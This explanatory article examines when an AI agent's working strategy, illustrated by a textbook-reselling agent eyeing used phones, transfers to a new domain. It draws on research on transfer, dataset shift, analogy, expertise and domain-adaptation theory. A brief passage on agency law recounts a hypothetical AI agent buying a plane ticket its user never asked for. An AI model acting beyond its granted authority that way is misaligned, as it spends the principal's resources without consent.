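# How an agent should judge whether a working strategy transfers to a new domain

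## Strategies, domains and what transfer means

Transfer is the use in one setting of something learned in another. Psychologists have studied it since the start of the twentieth century, mostly in schools, and machine-learning researchers later adopted the word for models that use data from one task to help learn another. The subject has become practical now that companies give AI systems money, accounts and standing instructions. When such a system does well at one kind of work and then meets another that looks much the same, somebody, perhaps the system itself, has to judge whether what worked before will work again.

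An agent is a person, company or computer program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents act on behalf of another person or organisation, called the principal, a term that comes from law. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a legal definition in which the relationship arises when both parties agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses "principals" for everyone whose instructions a model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, including the businesses that build on its models and the people who use them.

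A strategy is a rule by which an agent chooses actions in a given kind of situation. It may be explicit, like a shop's pricing policy, or learned without ever being written down, like a driver's habits or the behaviour of a trained neural network. The home domain is the setting where the strategy has worked for the agent. The new domain is the setting where the agent is considering using it. The boundary between domains is partly a matter of judgement. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, point out that even a repeat of an old task differs a little in time or place, so no absolute line separates transfer from ordinary learning.

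### An agent that sells textbooks

Suppose a small company gives an AI agent some money and an account on an online marketplace so that it can buy used textbooks and resell them at a profit. The agent looks up what copies of the same edition have sold for over the past month, buys when a seller asks at least 30% less, and relists the book near the going price. On average, it pays $20 for a book, sells it for $32 and spends $7 on fees and postage, which leaves a profit of $5, or 25% of the purchase price. It has done this a few thousand times. The textbook market is the agent's home domain, and the rule for buying and relisting is its strategy.

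Then the agent comes across a new domain, used phones. Private sellers list them on the same site with a photo and a short description, and the asking prices for one model vary about as widely as those for one edition of a chemistry textbook. Some listings are priced 30% below recent sales. The agent could start buying immediately without changing its rule, and the company, which has seen only good results, might well be pleased.

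### When a strategy transfers, and when it does harm

A strategy transfers when it works well enough in the new domain to be worth using there. Psychologists use "transfer" more broadly, to mean any effect of earlier learning on later performance, good or bad.

Negative transfer occurs when using an old strategy in a new domain gives worse results than starting without it. For example, a driver used to a manual gearbox who borrows an automatic may reach for the clutch when slowing for a junction, hit the brake with the left foot instead, and stop abruptly in traffic. Someone who had never driven a manual would not make this mistake. But the same driver still steers, judges gaps and reads the road better than a novice. The old skill both helps and hurts on the same journey, so it makes little sense to ask whether driving transfers as a whole.

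The same mechanism can both help and harm. Perkins and Salomon describe a person who rents a small truck to move house and responds correctly to the steering wheel and gear shift almost automatically. Pressing for the clutch is also a practised response to a familiar cue, and the cue doesn't show when the response is wrong. The abstract of *Interface changes causing accidents*, a study of expert operators at work, likewise attributes accidents to new devices that the operator wrongly perceives as familiar.

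"Worse than starting without it" needs a baseline, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, insist on comparing a learner with itself. Write $A$ for the learner, $S$ for what it brings from home, $T$ for what it has from the new domain, and $R_T$ for its expected error in the new domain. The negative transfer gap is

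$$R_T(A(S,T)) - R_T(A(\varnothing,T)),$$

the error with the home material minus the error of the same learner without it. If the gap is above zero, negative transfer has occurred. For the textbook agent, then, the right comparison is the same agent entering the phone trade with the same budget and no rule. A dealer with ten years in phones would beat it either way, and that tells nothing about whether the textbook rule did harm.

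A strategy can also fail to transfer without any negative transfer. Suppose the textbook rule loses an average of $20 per phone. If starting fresh would have earned $10 per phone, even with beginner's mistakes, the rule did harm. If starting fresh would have lost $40 per phone, the rule helped, but it still isn't worth using because it loses money.

The baseline also changes over time. Wang and colleagues note that a learner with no labelled data from the new domain can do little better than guess, so old data will seldom make it worse. Once the learner has plenty of new data, old data from even a slightly different domain can hurt its performance. Perkins and Salomon report something close to the opposite for people, in whom negative transfer typically causes trouble only early on because they correct for it with experience. Both can be true, because a person who keeps hitting the brake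 when reaching for the clutch learns to stop reaching for it, whereas a learning algorithm may go on using the old data unless its designers give it a way to discard what doesn't fit. Wang and colleagues also observe that new data can provide a way to do this, since the algorithm can use it to identify which parts of the old data still apply.

Researchers can test transfer fairly directly in AI agents by running the same agent with and without its past experience. Many agents now keep a memory, a store of notes from earlier tasks that they search before starting a new one. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent on six sets of programming tasks, each time giving it notes only from the other five. When the notes were short general lessons, the average share of tasks it solved in at least one of three tries rose from 52.3% to 56.0%. When they were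 raw records of past commands, the average still rose slightly, to 53.4%, but this hid a drop from 31.5% to 27.0% on tasks in a command-line terminal.

Whether memory helps an agent in a new domain depends as much on the domain as on the memory. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that memory from each of three other environments raised an agent's success on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. Memory carried into AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, lowered the agent's success there every time. The experiments do not show which part of the remembered behaviour caused the difference.

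*STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a more dramatic case. It compared seven agent memories with an agent that had none, and most of the memories helped. But Hermes, an open-source agent with its own built-in memory, completed 30.4% of standard AppWorld tasks, against 62.8% for the agent without memory. In one family of simulated science tasks, Hermes scored −100 where the memoryless agent solved the problem. Hermes had retrieved step-by-step instructions for an opposite goal and followed them exactly. The comparison falls short of the standard that Wang and colleagues set, because Hermes is a whole agent framework and some of the gap may come from differences other than memory. Still, Hermes received the outcome of every task as it went along, and any correction this brought was too small to stop it from averaging about half the memoryless score over the full run.

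### Three ways domains can differ

A rule that works for books may fail for phones because the mix of cases differs, the same action has a different result, or other people react to the agent's arrival.

A shift in cases means that the same kinds of case occur in both domains but in different proportions. Statisticians call it covariate shift. Suppose that, for both textbooks and phones, clear listings with sharp photos and a full description return 30% on the agent's money and vague ones lose 20%. Nine in ten textbook listings are clear, so the average return is 25%. If only four in ten phone listings are clear, the same rule returns nothing, although everything the agent learned about listings remains true. This is easy to fix, because the agent can see the new mix by browsing before it spends any money, and its records already show that it should skip vague listings. But *Shift Happens*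 (2021) states, for classifiers, that a shift in cases does harm when the model was already imperfect. Vague textbook listings were rare, so the agent has little evidence about them, and it would now rely on that evidence for most phone listings.

A shift in the rule, or concept shift, means that the same action on the same kind of case has a different result. Suppose an agent buys only from clear listings priced 30% below recent sales. For a textbook, a price like that usually means a graduate wants to free up shelf space. For a phone, it may mean a worn battery, a network lock or a theft report, none of which shows in a photo. If the agent pays $200 for a phone that works, it sells for $290 and leaves a profit of $60 after $30 in fees and postage. A faulty one sells for $90, and the agent loses $140 after the same costs. If four in ten of these phones are faulty, the agent loses an average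 of $20 a phone, while the same kind of listing earned 30% on textbooks.

The agent can learn this only from the results of phone purchases, its own or someone else's. Browsing will not reveal it, because the listings look right, and neither will the agent's past record, however long. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type of shift for any model that learns from examples, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between what it observes and what follows.

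Real changes do not always sort themselves so neatly. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) offers rising wages as an example of a shift in cases, since a lender's old model of income and creditworthiness slowly goes stale as everyone earns more. But if a given salary now signals less about a borrower than it used to, the rule has shifted as well. The classification depends partly on what the agent can observe. Give the textbook agent a reliable test for hidden faults and the phone problem becomes a shift in cases, with more faulty goods than before and a known result for each. Without the test, the agent faces a shift in the rule. Phones also have features with no counterpart in books, battery health among them, and Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, count differences in the available features and in the possible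 outcomes as further ways for two domains to diverge. (The formal conditions for carrying a result across these gaps need some probability notation and come later.)

The remaining difference is how people respond to the agent's own buying. A graduate selling one chemistry textbook will probably never list another, and has no reason to study who bought it. Some phone sellers list every day. They will notice that clear listings at 30% off now sell within minutes, and they can raise their prices or, if they are dishonest, write that kind of listing for phones that barely work. Rival resellers can also copy the agent and bid up the price of bargains. Past phone data doesn't include these responses because they happen only after the agent starts buying.

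Researchers call the general problem performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts once someone acts on it. *Performative Prediction* (2020) lists traffic forecasts that alter traffic, and stock price predictions that affect prices by driving trading. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a family learns that a model predicts students' success from the number of books in the household, and buys books in response. To the agent, such reactions may look like a shift in cases (fewer bargains) or a shift in the rule (bargains that now signal a problem). They differ from other shifts because their size depends on what the agent does.

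### Does it work, can the agent tell, and may it go?

When people say that an agent "can" move into a new line of business, they combine three separate claims. The first is that the strategy works there, which depends on facts about phones, sellers and prices, whatever anyone believes. The second is that the agent can tell in advance whether it will work, which depends on its evidence and on how well it knows the limits of its own competence. The third is that the agent is allowed to enter that business, which depends on the authority its principal has given it.

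The answers can easily differ. The textbook rule might earn 25% on phones even though the agent has no good grounds for expecting it to. The agent might have excellent grounds but also a standing instruction to deal only in books. Or the company might approve phones in good faith, though its approval wouldn't improve their batteries.

Zhang and colleagues divide the problem of transfer into what to transfer, how, and when, and find that most research has addressed only the first two. Judging when to transfer is hard even for experts. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that real experts may feel no doubt as they leave their field, because a problem that looks familiar triggers the same quick recognition that works well within it. The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments, but if Mars is right, an agent's ease with phones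 is poor evidence that its strategy will work on them.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats authority, or permission to act, as one of the main ways the law limits what an agent does. It retells a story about an AI agent that buys a plane ticket to Japan because its user wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The trip might well produce the ingredients, but the user would object that they hadn't asked for a plane ticket.

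### Two ways to be wrong

The textbook agent can wrongly extend its strategy to phones or wrongly stay with books. If each phone loses $20 and the agent buys 500 before anyone stops it, the company loses $10,000, the profit on 2,000 textbooks. If nearly all the phones would have been sound, an agent that stays with books gives up close to $30,000 on the same 500.

The accounts show what an agent loses by extending a strategy wrongly, but not the money it never made by holding back, so a principal who reviews them will tend to see rashness and overlook timidity. Teachers have long worried more about the failure to transfer. Perkins and Salomon are far more concerned with pupils who fail to use what they know, such as the student who shows a grammar skill in the English test but not in everyday speech, than with pupils who carry a habit too far. Anthropic makes a related point about caution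 in its own models: "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", and holding back has a real downside even when it is justified. A flat ban on leaving the home domain would spare the company every bad phone, but the company would also lose every new market in which the strategy would have worked.

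## Surface similarity and shared causes

To avoid both mistakes, an agent has to know which similarities between two markets matter. Listings for used phones and used textbooks both have photos, short descriptions and a wide range of asking prices. These are surface similarities, which are similarities in features that are easy to see, whether or not they affect the outcome. Shared causes are similarities in the factors that made the strategy work.

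A textbook's ISBN identifies its title and edition. Every copy with the same ISBN has the same pages, and a student who needs that edition for a course will accept almost any copy that isn't falling apart. The agent can therefore use last month's sales to predict what the next copy will sell for. A phone's model name is much less useful for predicting its price, because it doesn't reveal hidden faults. The agent can still look up recent sales and get a figure that looks just as precise, but that figure is an average over phones whose condition the agent can't see.

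Two domains can also share causes when they look nothing alike. A sealed printer cartridge has a part number that identifies what the buyer will get, and people sell cartridges cheaply because they have replaced the printer, not because the ink is bad. The textbook rule might therefore work well for cartridges, but an agent that looked only for goods resembling books would never try it on them.

### The fortress and the tumour

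People often miss this second kind of likeness. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The best answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

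Some students had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force, so the general splits the army into small groups that take different roads and meet at the fortress. Armies and rays look very different, but both plans work because forces too weak to do harm along any one path add up where they meet.

| What the students had | Share who proposed converging rays |
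|---|---|
| No story | 8% of 50 |
| The story, and a hint to use it | 76% of 47 |
| The story among two unrelated ones, no hint | 20% of 15 |
| The story among two unrelated ones, and a hint | 92% of 12 |
| The story alone, no hint | 41% of 17 |

The figures come from three separate experiments, and the groups of 12 and 15 are small. Still, the gap between 20% and 92% is unlikely to be due to chance, and forgetting doesn't explain it, since both groups recalled the story about equally well. Two of the three students who succeeded without a hint gave only partial answers and said they had not thought of using the stories. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint helped.

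People recall an old case mostly because the new one looks like it on the surface. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which people had to argue for a course of action in a situation that paralleled the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also looked like the film on the surface, 70% used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when it did not.

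Gick and Holyoak also tried a misleading story, in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of the ten students who read it proposed cutting or tunnelling through to the tumour, compared with 43% of the other students, although the puzzle rules out an operation. This is weaker evidence of rash transfer than it seems, because the experimenters had asked for every idea, four of the eight needed a prompt to use the story, and most students who suggested an operation thought it dubious. Even a good analogy reduced the number of other ideas students offered. In the second experiment, those who read the original story averaged 1.2 other ideas, compared with 2.1 for those who read no story.

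### Common elements and common structure

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued that practice at one task improves another only to the extent that the two have elements in common. They were disputing the belief, then influential in schools, that Latin and mathematics strengthen the mind in general. Their claim fits much everyday experience, but it doesn't settle what counts as an element. Textbooks and phones have sellers, photos and postage in common. The fortress and the tumour share an element only if "weak forces add up where they meet" counts as one, and only someone who already knows why the general's plan worked can pick that out.

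In Gentner's structure-mapping theory, two sets of things are analogous when they share the same system of relations, however different the things themselves are. A person first lines up the relations and pairs the things that play the same role, the fortress with the tumour and the army with the rays. People prefer to match relations that are connected, for instance by cause and effect, over isolated ones. Anything in the old case that is missing from the new one then becomes a candidate inference about the new case, which the person finally checks against the facts.

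The agent matches the textbook to the phone and the product code to the model name. The candidate inference is that past sales under one model name will predict the price of the next phone with that name. If the agent doesn't check this inference, the textbook rule goes wrong. But the mapping also helps to expose the problem because, as Gentner notes, differences between things in matching roles tend to stand out. Comparing the product code with the model name gives the agent reason to ask whether both determine what the buyer gets.

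One of Gick and Holyoak's results supports the idea that relations matter. In another version of the story, the general sends small groups down the same roads to stage an impressive parade instead of an attack. The two stories describe the manoeuvre in almost the same words, and separate raters judged them about equally likely to suggest converging rays. But only 49% of the students who read about the parade found the answer, compared with 76% of those who read about the attack. The plan was harder to carry over when the general had a different reason for dividing the army.

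A close structural match can still mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars does because it is also freezing. But cold hinders life, and ancient Mars was probably warmer, so life is less likely on present-day Mars despite the closer match.

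### Which likenesses count

An agent can't judge an analogy just by counting similarities and subtracting differences, because the count doesn't establish which ones are relevant. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. But an agent could keep listing similarities between books and phones indefinitely (both fit in a padded envelope, both have a front and a back) without learning anything about profit.

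The philosopher Mary Hesse imagined the two domains as columns in a table. Horizontal relations are the likenesses between the columns, and vertical relations hold within each one, as when a product code makes past prices informative. Hesse accepted an analogy only if the domains had some observable likeness, the analogy rested on causal relations in the familiar domain, and none of that domain's essential properties or causes was known to differ in the new one. Physicists once understood the flow of heat by analogy with the flow of a fluid. When they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, the analogy became unacceptable on Hesse's account, however many likenesses remained.

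The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. A worn battery, for example, greatly affects a phone's resale price but hardly affects its postage. Paul Bartha's more recent account allows for this. It first requires a clear connection, in the familiar domain, between the known similarities and the result. The same kind of connection must also be possible in the new domain, and a single critical difference is enough to block the inference.

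One difference can outweigh many similarities because most of the similarities were only indirect evidence. Similar photos and a similar spread of prices made it somewhat more likely that phone prices work the way book prices do. Once the agent knows directly that a model name doesn't determine a phone's value, no number of indirect hints should persuade it otherwise. The difference outweighs the similarities only if the strategy depends on the missing cause. If it just reduces the return on each sale by a few dollars, the agent should adjust its estimates and keep using the strategy.

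John Norton, another philosopher, doubts that any general rule can sort good analogies from bad, and argues that each one depends on particular facts about the case. If Norton is right, the agent will have to learn about phones to decide whether to trade them, because it can't settle the question with a similarity score.

### Experts at the edge of their field

Mars argues that knowing one market well can make someone a poor judge of a neighbouring one. Mars calls this Transitive Expert Error, the misuse of sound expertise on problems that resemble the expert's own but have different causes. Experts make this error partly because they quickly recognise familiar features, and partly because their reputation in their own field keeps both them and their audience confident. Three conditions make it more likely: words that mean different things in the two fields, pressure to answer at once, and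 slow feedback. All three apply to a move from trading books to trading phones. "Good condition" describes the whole of a book but perhaps only the screen of a phone, bargains sell within minutes, and a buyer may not report a fault for weeks.

Mars's main example is the 2008 financial crisis, in which analysts trained in physics priced risk with models borrowed from physics. The equations fitted both fields, but traders, unlike particles, change their behaviour in response to a model. Mars also predicts similar errors in AI systems that route each question to one of several specialised components. A question about how a net handles a sudden load might go to the component for computer networks, even if the asker meant another kind of net. Many routers must pick a component even when none fits.

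All of this is theoretical, including the abstract's claim that experts in such situations "reliably underperform novices". The routing examples are hypothetical, and the 2008 case includes no novices who priced the same securities and did better.

*Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) cites one study in which expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply a new tax rule correctly after reading about it, and another in which expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to a new bidding procedure. In *Inflexibility of experts* (2007), a familiar solution kept even chess experts from finding a better one on the same board.

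Kilov (2020), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, collects more cases, some of which are weaker evidence of negative transfer than they appear. Professional baseball hitters failed to hit pitches from the softball champion Jenny Finch, though the ball was bigger and slower than the ones they were used to. Their skill did not transfer, but nobody showed that it made them worse than people who had never held a bat. The accountants' case comes closer to showing negative transfer, because novices roughly approximate the experts without their old habit. Kilov also warns against overstating the point, since some skills, such as reading, carry over to many settings. The experiments support a modest version of Mars's claim, that expertise sometimes does harm when a practised response no longer fits, but they do not show how often this happens.

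In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed that an intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They agreed on this even though Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement and Klein had spent his studying the successes of firefighters and nurses. An experienced fire commander's sense that a building will collapse can meet both conditions, while a trader's hunch about a single stock fails the first. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because a lucky guess and a skilled judgement can feel the same.

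The two conditions apply to each task separately. Kahneman and Klein call uneven skill within one profession "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. For example, an auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. The agent that sells textbooks meets both conditions for books, because it has made thousands of sales and seen a clear result each time. It has had no practice selling phones, so it doesn't meet both conditions there, even if the phone market turns out to be regular.

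Kahneman and Klein's account partly conflicts with Mars's. They report that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence, and they associate this with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. This is an impression from Klein's fieldwork, without a measured comparison, but it suggests that experts can learn the limits of their competence if they face consequences for exceeding them.

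### When looks are a good guide

Comparing appearances is much faster than checking causes, and Gentner points out that in ordinary life, things that look alike often do share deeper relations. A person who meets an unfamiliar breed of dog is right to expect it to bite, bark and eat meat. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin made a successful prediction from little more than a list of similarities. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including colour, crooked path, noise and a sulphurous smell. Metal points attracted the fluid, so Franklin suggested that they would attract lightning too, though nobody knew of a causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points.

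A resemblance is stronger evidence of shared causes when it is less common among domains where the causes differ. Suppose an agent could enter 100 markets, and 60 of them share the causes that make its strategy work. If 80% of those 60 look like its home market and 30% of the other 40 do, then 60 markets look familiar, and 48 of them (80%) share the causes. But if 80% of the other 40 also look familiar, only 60% of the familiar-looking markets share the causes, so the agent does no better than if it had chosen at random.

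Surface similarity is therefore most useful when the visible features and the result have the same causes. Dogs look and behave alike because they share ancestors. Lightning itself produces its colour and noise. Textbook and phone listings look alike largely because the website gives every seller the same form, so lawnmower listings would look just as familiar. Appearances are even less useful when someone profits by faking them, as a dishonest phone seller does with a clear photo and a tidy description. Some image classifiers have also relied on misleading cues that happened to accompany the right answer in their training pictures.

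Resemblance is still a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, as long as the agent doesn't treat it as proof that a strategy will transfer. Franklin wrote "Let the experiment be made" at the end of his argument because the resemblance still had to be tested.

### Listing the causes and checking them

The agent can list the reasons its rule was profitable for textbooks and check whether each one holds for phones before it buys any.

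| What made the rule work for textbooks | Does it hold for phones? | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The product code settles what the buyer gets | No: the model name leaves out battery, locks and faults | Already known |
| Sellers ask little because they want the space | Unknown: some are upgrading, others may be hiding a fault | Buy a few phones and test them |
| Prices stay steady between purchase and resale | Unknown: a new model may push them down | Read past sales, at no cost |
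| Fees and postage leave a profit | Yes for a working phone: $30 on a $290 sale | Read the fee schedule |
| Sellers don't react to the agent's buying | Doubtful: some list phones every day | Buy, and watch how listings change |

The "no" in the first row is enough to rule out using the textbook rule unchanged, but not necessarily to rule out phones. The agent could try to restore the missing cause by buying only phones that come with a trustworthy test report or a right of return. That would be a new strategy, which might find fewer bargains, and the agent would have to check it too. Next, the agent should settle the unknowns that cost nothing to check, before any that require a purchase.

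Writing the left-hand column is harder than checking it. For each feature of the home market, the agent can ask whether the profit would have survived without it. The site's colour scheme fails this test at once, and the product code passes. Past losses are informative too, because they show what was missing when the rule failed. Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has already ended in disaster and each member takes two minutes to write down why. "The phones were stolen" is the kind of answer that may never come up while everyone is discussing how well the books have sold. (Causal diagrams, which the next section introduces, give such a list a more exact form.)

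Some causes are especially easy to overlook because they never varied in the original domain. Every textbook the agent has traded had a product code, so its records cannot show what happens when the code is missing, and more sales like these would not help. The agent is more likely to learn of such a cause from someone who already sells phones, or from its own results in a market where the cause is absent.

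## Formal conditions for carrying a result to a new domain

An agent can use a list of causes to see that phones differ from textbooks, but not to work out how badly the textbook rule might do with phones or which of its past results still apply. Learning theorists have proved upper limits on how often a rule can go wrong in a new domain. Researchers in causal inference, who study how to work out the effects of actions from data, have proved when someone can take a result from one population and recalculate it for another. All of these theorems depend on facts about the new domain that the agent can't get from its records of the old one.

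### A ceiling on error

Many methods for adapting a model to new data build on a theorem from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers rules that answer a yes-or-no question about each case. The textbook agent's question might be whether a listed item will resell at a profit, and its error is the share of listings for which it gets the answer wrong. For any rule $h$ in a fixed set of candidate rules,

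$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda.$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the rule's error at home and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is its error in the new domain.

The divergence, $d$, measures the difference between the two domains by how often the candidate rules disagree in each. For any two rules, the frequency with which they give different answers may change between the home domain and the new one, and $d$ is twice the largest such change across all pairs. A difference between the domains therefore affects $d$ only if it changes how often some pair of candidate rules disagrees.

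The last term, $\lambda$, is the joint error, which is the lowest sum of original-domain and new-domain error that any single candidate rule achieves.

Suppose the home error is 5%, half the divergence is 10 points and the joint error is 2%. The error in the new domain is then at most 17%, the sum of the three. To see why, suppose the best joint rule is wrong on 1% of listings in each domain. The agent's rule is wrong on 5% of home listings, so the two rules disagree on at most 6% of them. Their disagreement can be at most 10 points higher in the new domain, or 16%. Where the two rules agree, the agent's rule is wrong only if the joint rule is wrong too, which adds at most 1%.

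The 17% is only a ceiling, so the true error could be 3%. If the joint error is 40%, the ceiling rises to 55%, which is too high to be useful because a coin toss would be wrong only half the time. But a 40% joint error also means that no candidate rule has errors in the two domains that add up to less than 40%, so a rule with a 5% error in the original domain must have an error of at least 35% in the new one.

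### What the agent can measure

The agent can read its home error from its sales records. It can estimate the divergence by browsing listings, without buying anything, and then training a classifier to tell home cases from new ones, as Ben-David and colleagues do. If the best classifier mislabels 45% of the listings from each domain, half the divergence is 100 − 45 − 45 = 10 points. If the classifier makes no mistakes, half the divergence is 100 points and the ceiling is useless.

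The divergence between two domains depends on which rules are in the candidate set. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) illustrates this with two intermingled sets of points. A straight-line classifier can't separate them, but a more flexible one separates them fairly well, so the same data have two very different divergences.

Estimating the divergence from a sample also adds a margin for sampling error to the ceiling. For a set of rules with a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of 10, the margin at 95% confidence is about 57 percentage points with 10,000 listings from each domain, and still about 7 points with a million. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying which quantities have to be small than for calculating a phone dealer's error.

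The joint error is the main obstacle because it depends on the correct answers in the new domain, which the agent can't learn by browsing. Ben-David and colleagues expect the correct answers to differ little between domains in practice. That assumption is reasonable for one of their examples, a spam filter that moves to a new user, because people largely agree on what counts as spam. But an agent that wants to know whether phones work like textbooks can't rely on it, because whether the correct answers are similar is most of what the agent is trying to find out.

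Once the agent has some results from phones, it must decide how much weight to give its old records. Ben-David and colleagues work out the weighting that minimises their ceiling on the error. Under that weighting, the old records stop helping once the number of new results exceeds roughly the VC dimension divided by the square of $\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$. With a VC dimension of 10 and the first set of figures above, this happens at 10 / 0.12², or about 700 phone purchases. If the joint error is 40%, it happens at 10 / 0.5², or 40. These figures leave out sampling error and come from minimising the ceiling, not the error itself, but they show how few phone purchases it can take for thousands of textbook sales to stop helping when the domains differ.

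### Making two domains look alike

The divergence depends on how the agent describes its cases, so a designer might try to shrink it by choosing a description under which the domains look the same. Many adaptation methods train a neural network to find such a description while keeping the home error low. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show that this can increase the error in the new domain.

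In their example, home cases lie evenly between −1 and 0 on a line, and the right answer is "yes" for the upper half. New cases lie evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" for the lower half. The rule "yes between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both domains. Adding 1 to every home case and subtracting 1 from every new case spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so the divergence is zero. But "yes" is now right for the upper half at home and for the lower half in the new domain. Any rule that is right about a point in one domain is therefore wrong about it in the other, and the joint error rises from 0 to 100%.

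The textbook agent would do something similar if it described every item only by its discount and photo quality. Books and phones might then look much the same, because the description leaves out the product code.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the combined error can't fall below a certain level when the descriptions match but the overall share of "yes" answers differs enough between domains. Suppose 90% of textbooks and 60% of phones would make a profit, and the descriptions have exactly the same distribution in both markets. Any rule based on the descriptions will then produce "buy" equally often in both. That rate can't match both 90% and 60%, so the rule's error rates in the two markets must add up to at least 30%. Zhao and colleagues note that methods that make the descriptions match have failed in practice between closely related tasks, such as recognising the digits in two standard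 image collections, MNIST and SVHN.

### What no method can guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked which assumptions are enough to guarantee success when a method learns from home cases with their outcomes and from new cases without them. They considered every possible method of this kind, however clever.

| What the method may assume | Is success guaranteed? |
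|---|---|
| The domains have a low divergence, and some candidate rule does well in both | Yes |
| The domains have a low divergence, and identical cases have the same result in both | No |
| Some candidate rule does well in both, and identical cases have the same result in both | No |

For any method and any amount of data, there is a new domain that satisfies the assumptions but where the method has at least a 50% chance of getting half or more of the cases wrong.

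The middle row shows that a strategy can fail to transfer even when the new domain has similar cases and unchanged results. One of the paper's examples, retold here with prices, shows how. Suppose every textbook costs an odd number of dollars and resells at a profit, while every phone costs an even number and resells at a loss. The prices cover the same range, so no cutoff can tell the two markets apart. No price occurs in both markets, so no price has a different result in each. Yet an agent that chooses among price cutoffs will learn from textbooks to buy everything, and will lose money on every phone.

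If the agent describes real listings in fine detail, it will almost never see the same case twice, so the assumption that identical cases have the same result is true but hardly helps. The assumption becomes useful only when the agent groups cases into kinds, and then it has to know that the members of each kind behave alike.

The proof uses two possible new domains in which the cases look exactly the same but the results are opposite. A method without outcomes from the new domain receives the same data in both and has to treat them alike. Its error rates in the two domains therefore add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

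This rules out a guarantee based on these assumptions alone, but adaptation can still succeed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say that it clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines. A method might also rely on further assumptions, though these can be hard to satisfy. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data a method needs can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows. In some settings, most of that data can be cases without outcomes, which are easy to collect. The impossibility theorems no longer apply once the agent has outcomes from the new domain, which it could get from a probe (a small trial with bounded loss).

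### Recalculating a success rate

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, break a result into parts and ask which parts carry over to a new population. In their view, scientists are good at listing what could go wrong when they apply a finding elsewhere but seldom state what would justify applying it, preferring to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". The paper sets out conditions under which a finding is transportable, meaning that someone can calculate it for a new population without repeating the experiment there.

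A selection diagram is a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to their effects, with a square added wherever the two populations might differ. An arrow runs from each square to the variable it affects. Leaving a variable without a square means assuming that it depends on its causes in the same way in both populations. Someone who knew nothing about the new population would have to put a square on every variable, and then no finding would carry over.

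Their main example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. The diagram has a square on age but none on the outcome, so the treatment should work equally well for people of the same age in either city. The effect in New York is then

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

In this formula, $y$ is the outcome, $z$ is an age group, and $do(x)$ means that someone gives the treatment rather than just observing who takes it. An asterisk marks quantities from New York. The doctors take the success rate for each age group from the trial and weight it by the share of New Yorkers in that group.

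The textbook agent can do the same with kinds of item. Suppose a purchase succeeds if it makes a profit. A buyer can learn everything that matters about most textbooks from the code, but the condition of the copy also matters for some, such as those sold with a single-use password for online exercises. For phones, the code is enough only for the few still sealed in the box, and the condition of the rest matters a great deal.

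| Kind of item | Success rate at home | Share of textbooks | Share of phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code identifies it | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Condition matters | 30% | 20% | 80% |

The agent's overall success rate with textbooks is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78%. For phones, the formula gives 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42%.

The difference is large enough to change the decision. If a good phone earns $60 and a bad one loses $140, as in the earlier example, the agent needs a success rate of 70% to break even. An agent that carried over its 78% would expect to make about $16 a phone, but at 42% it would lose $56 a phone on average.

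### When the formula gives the wrong answer

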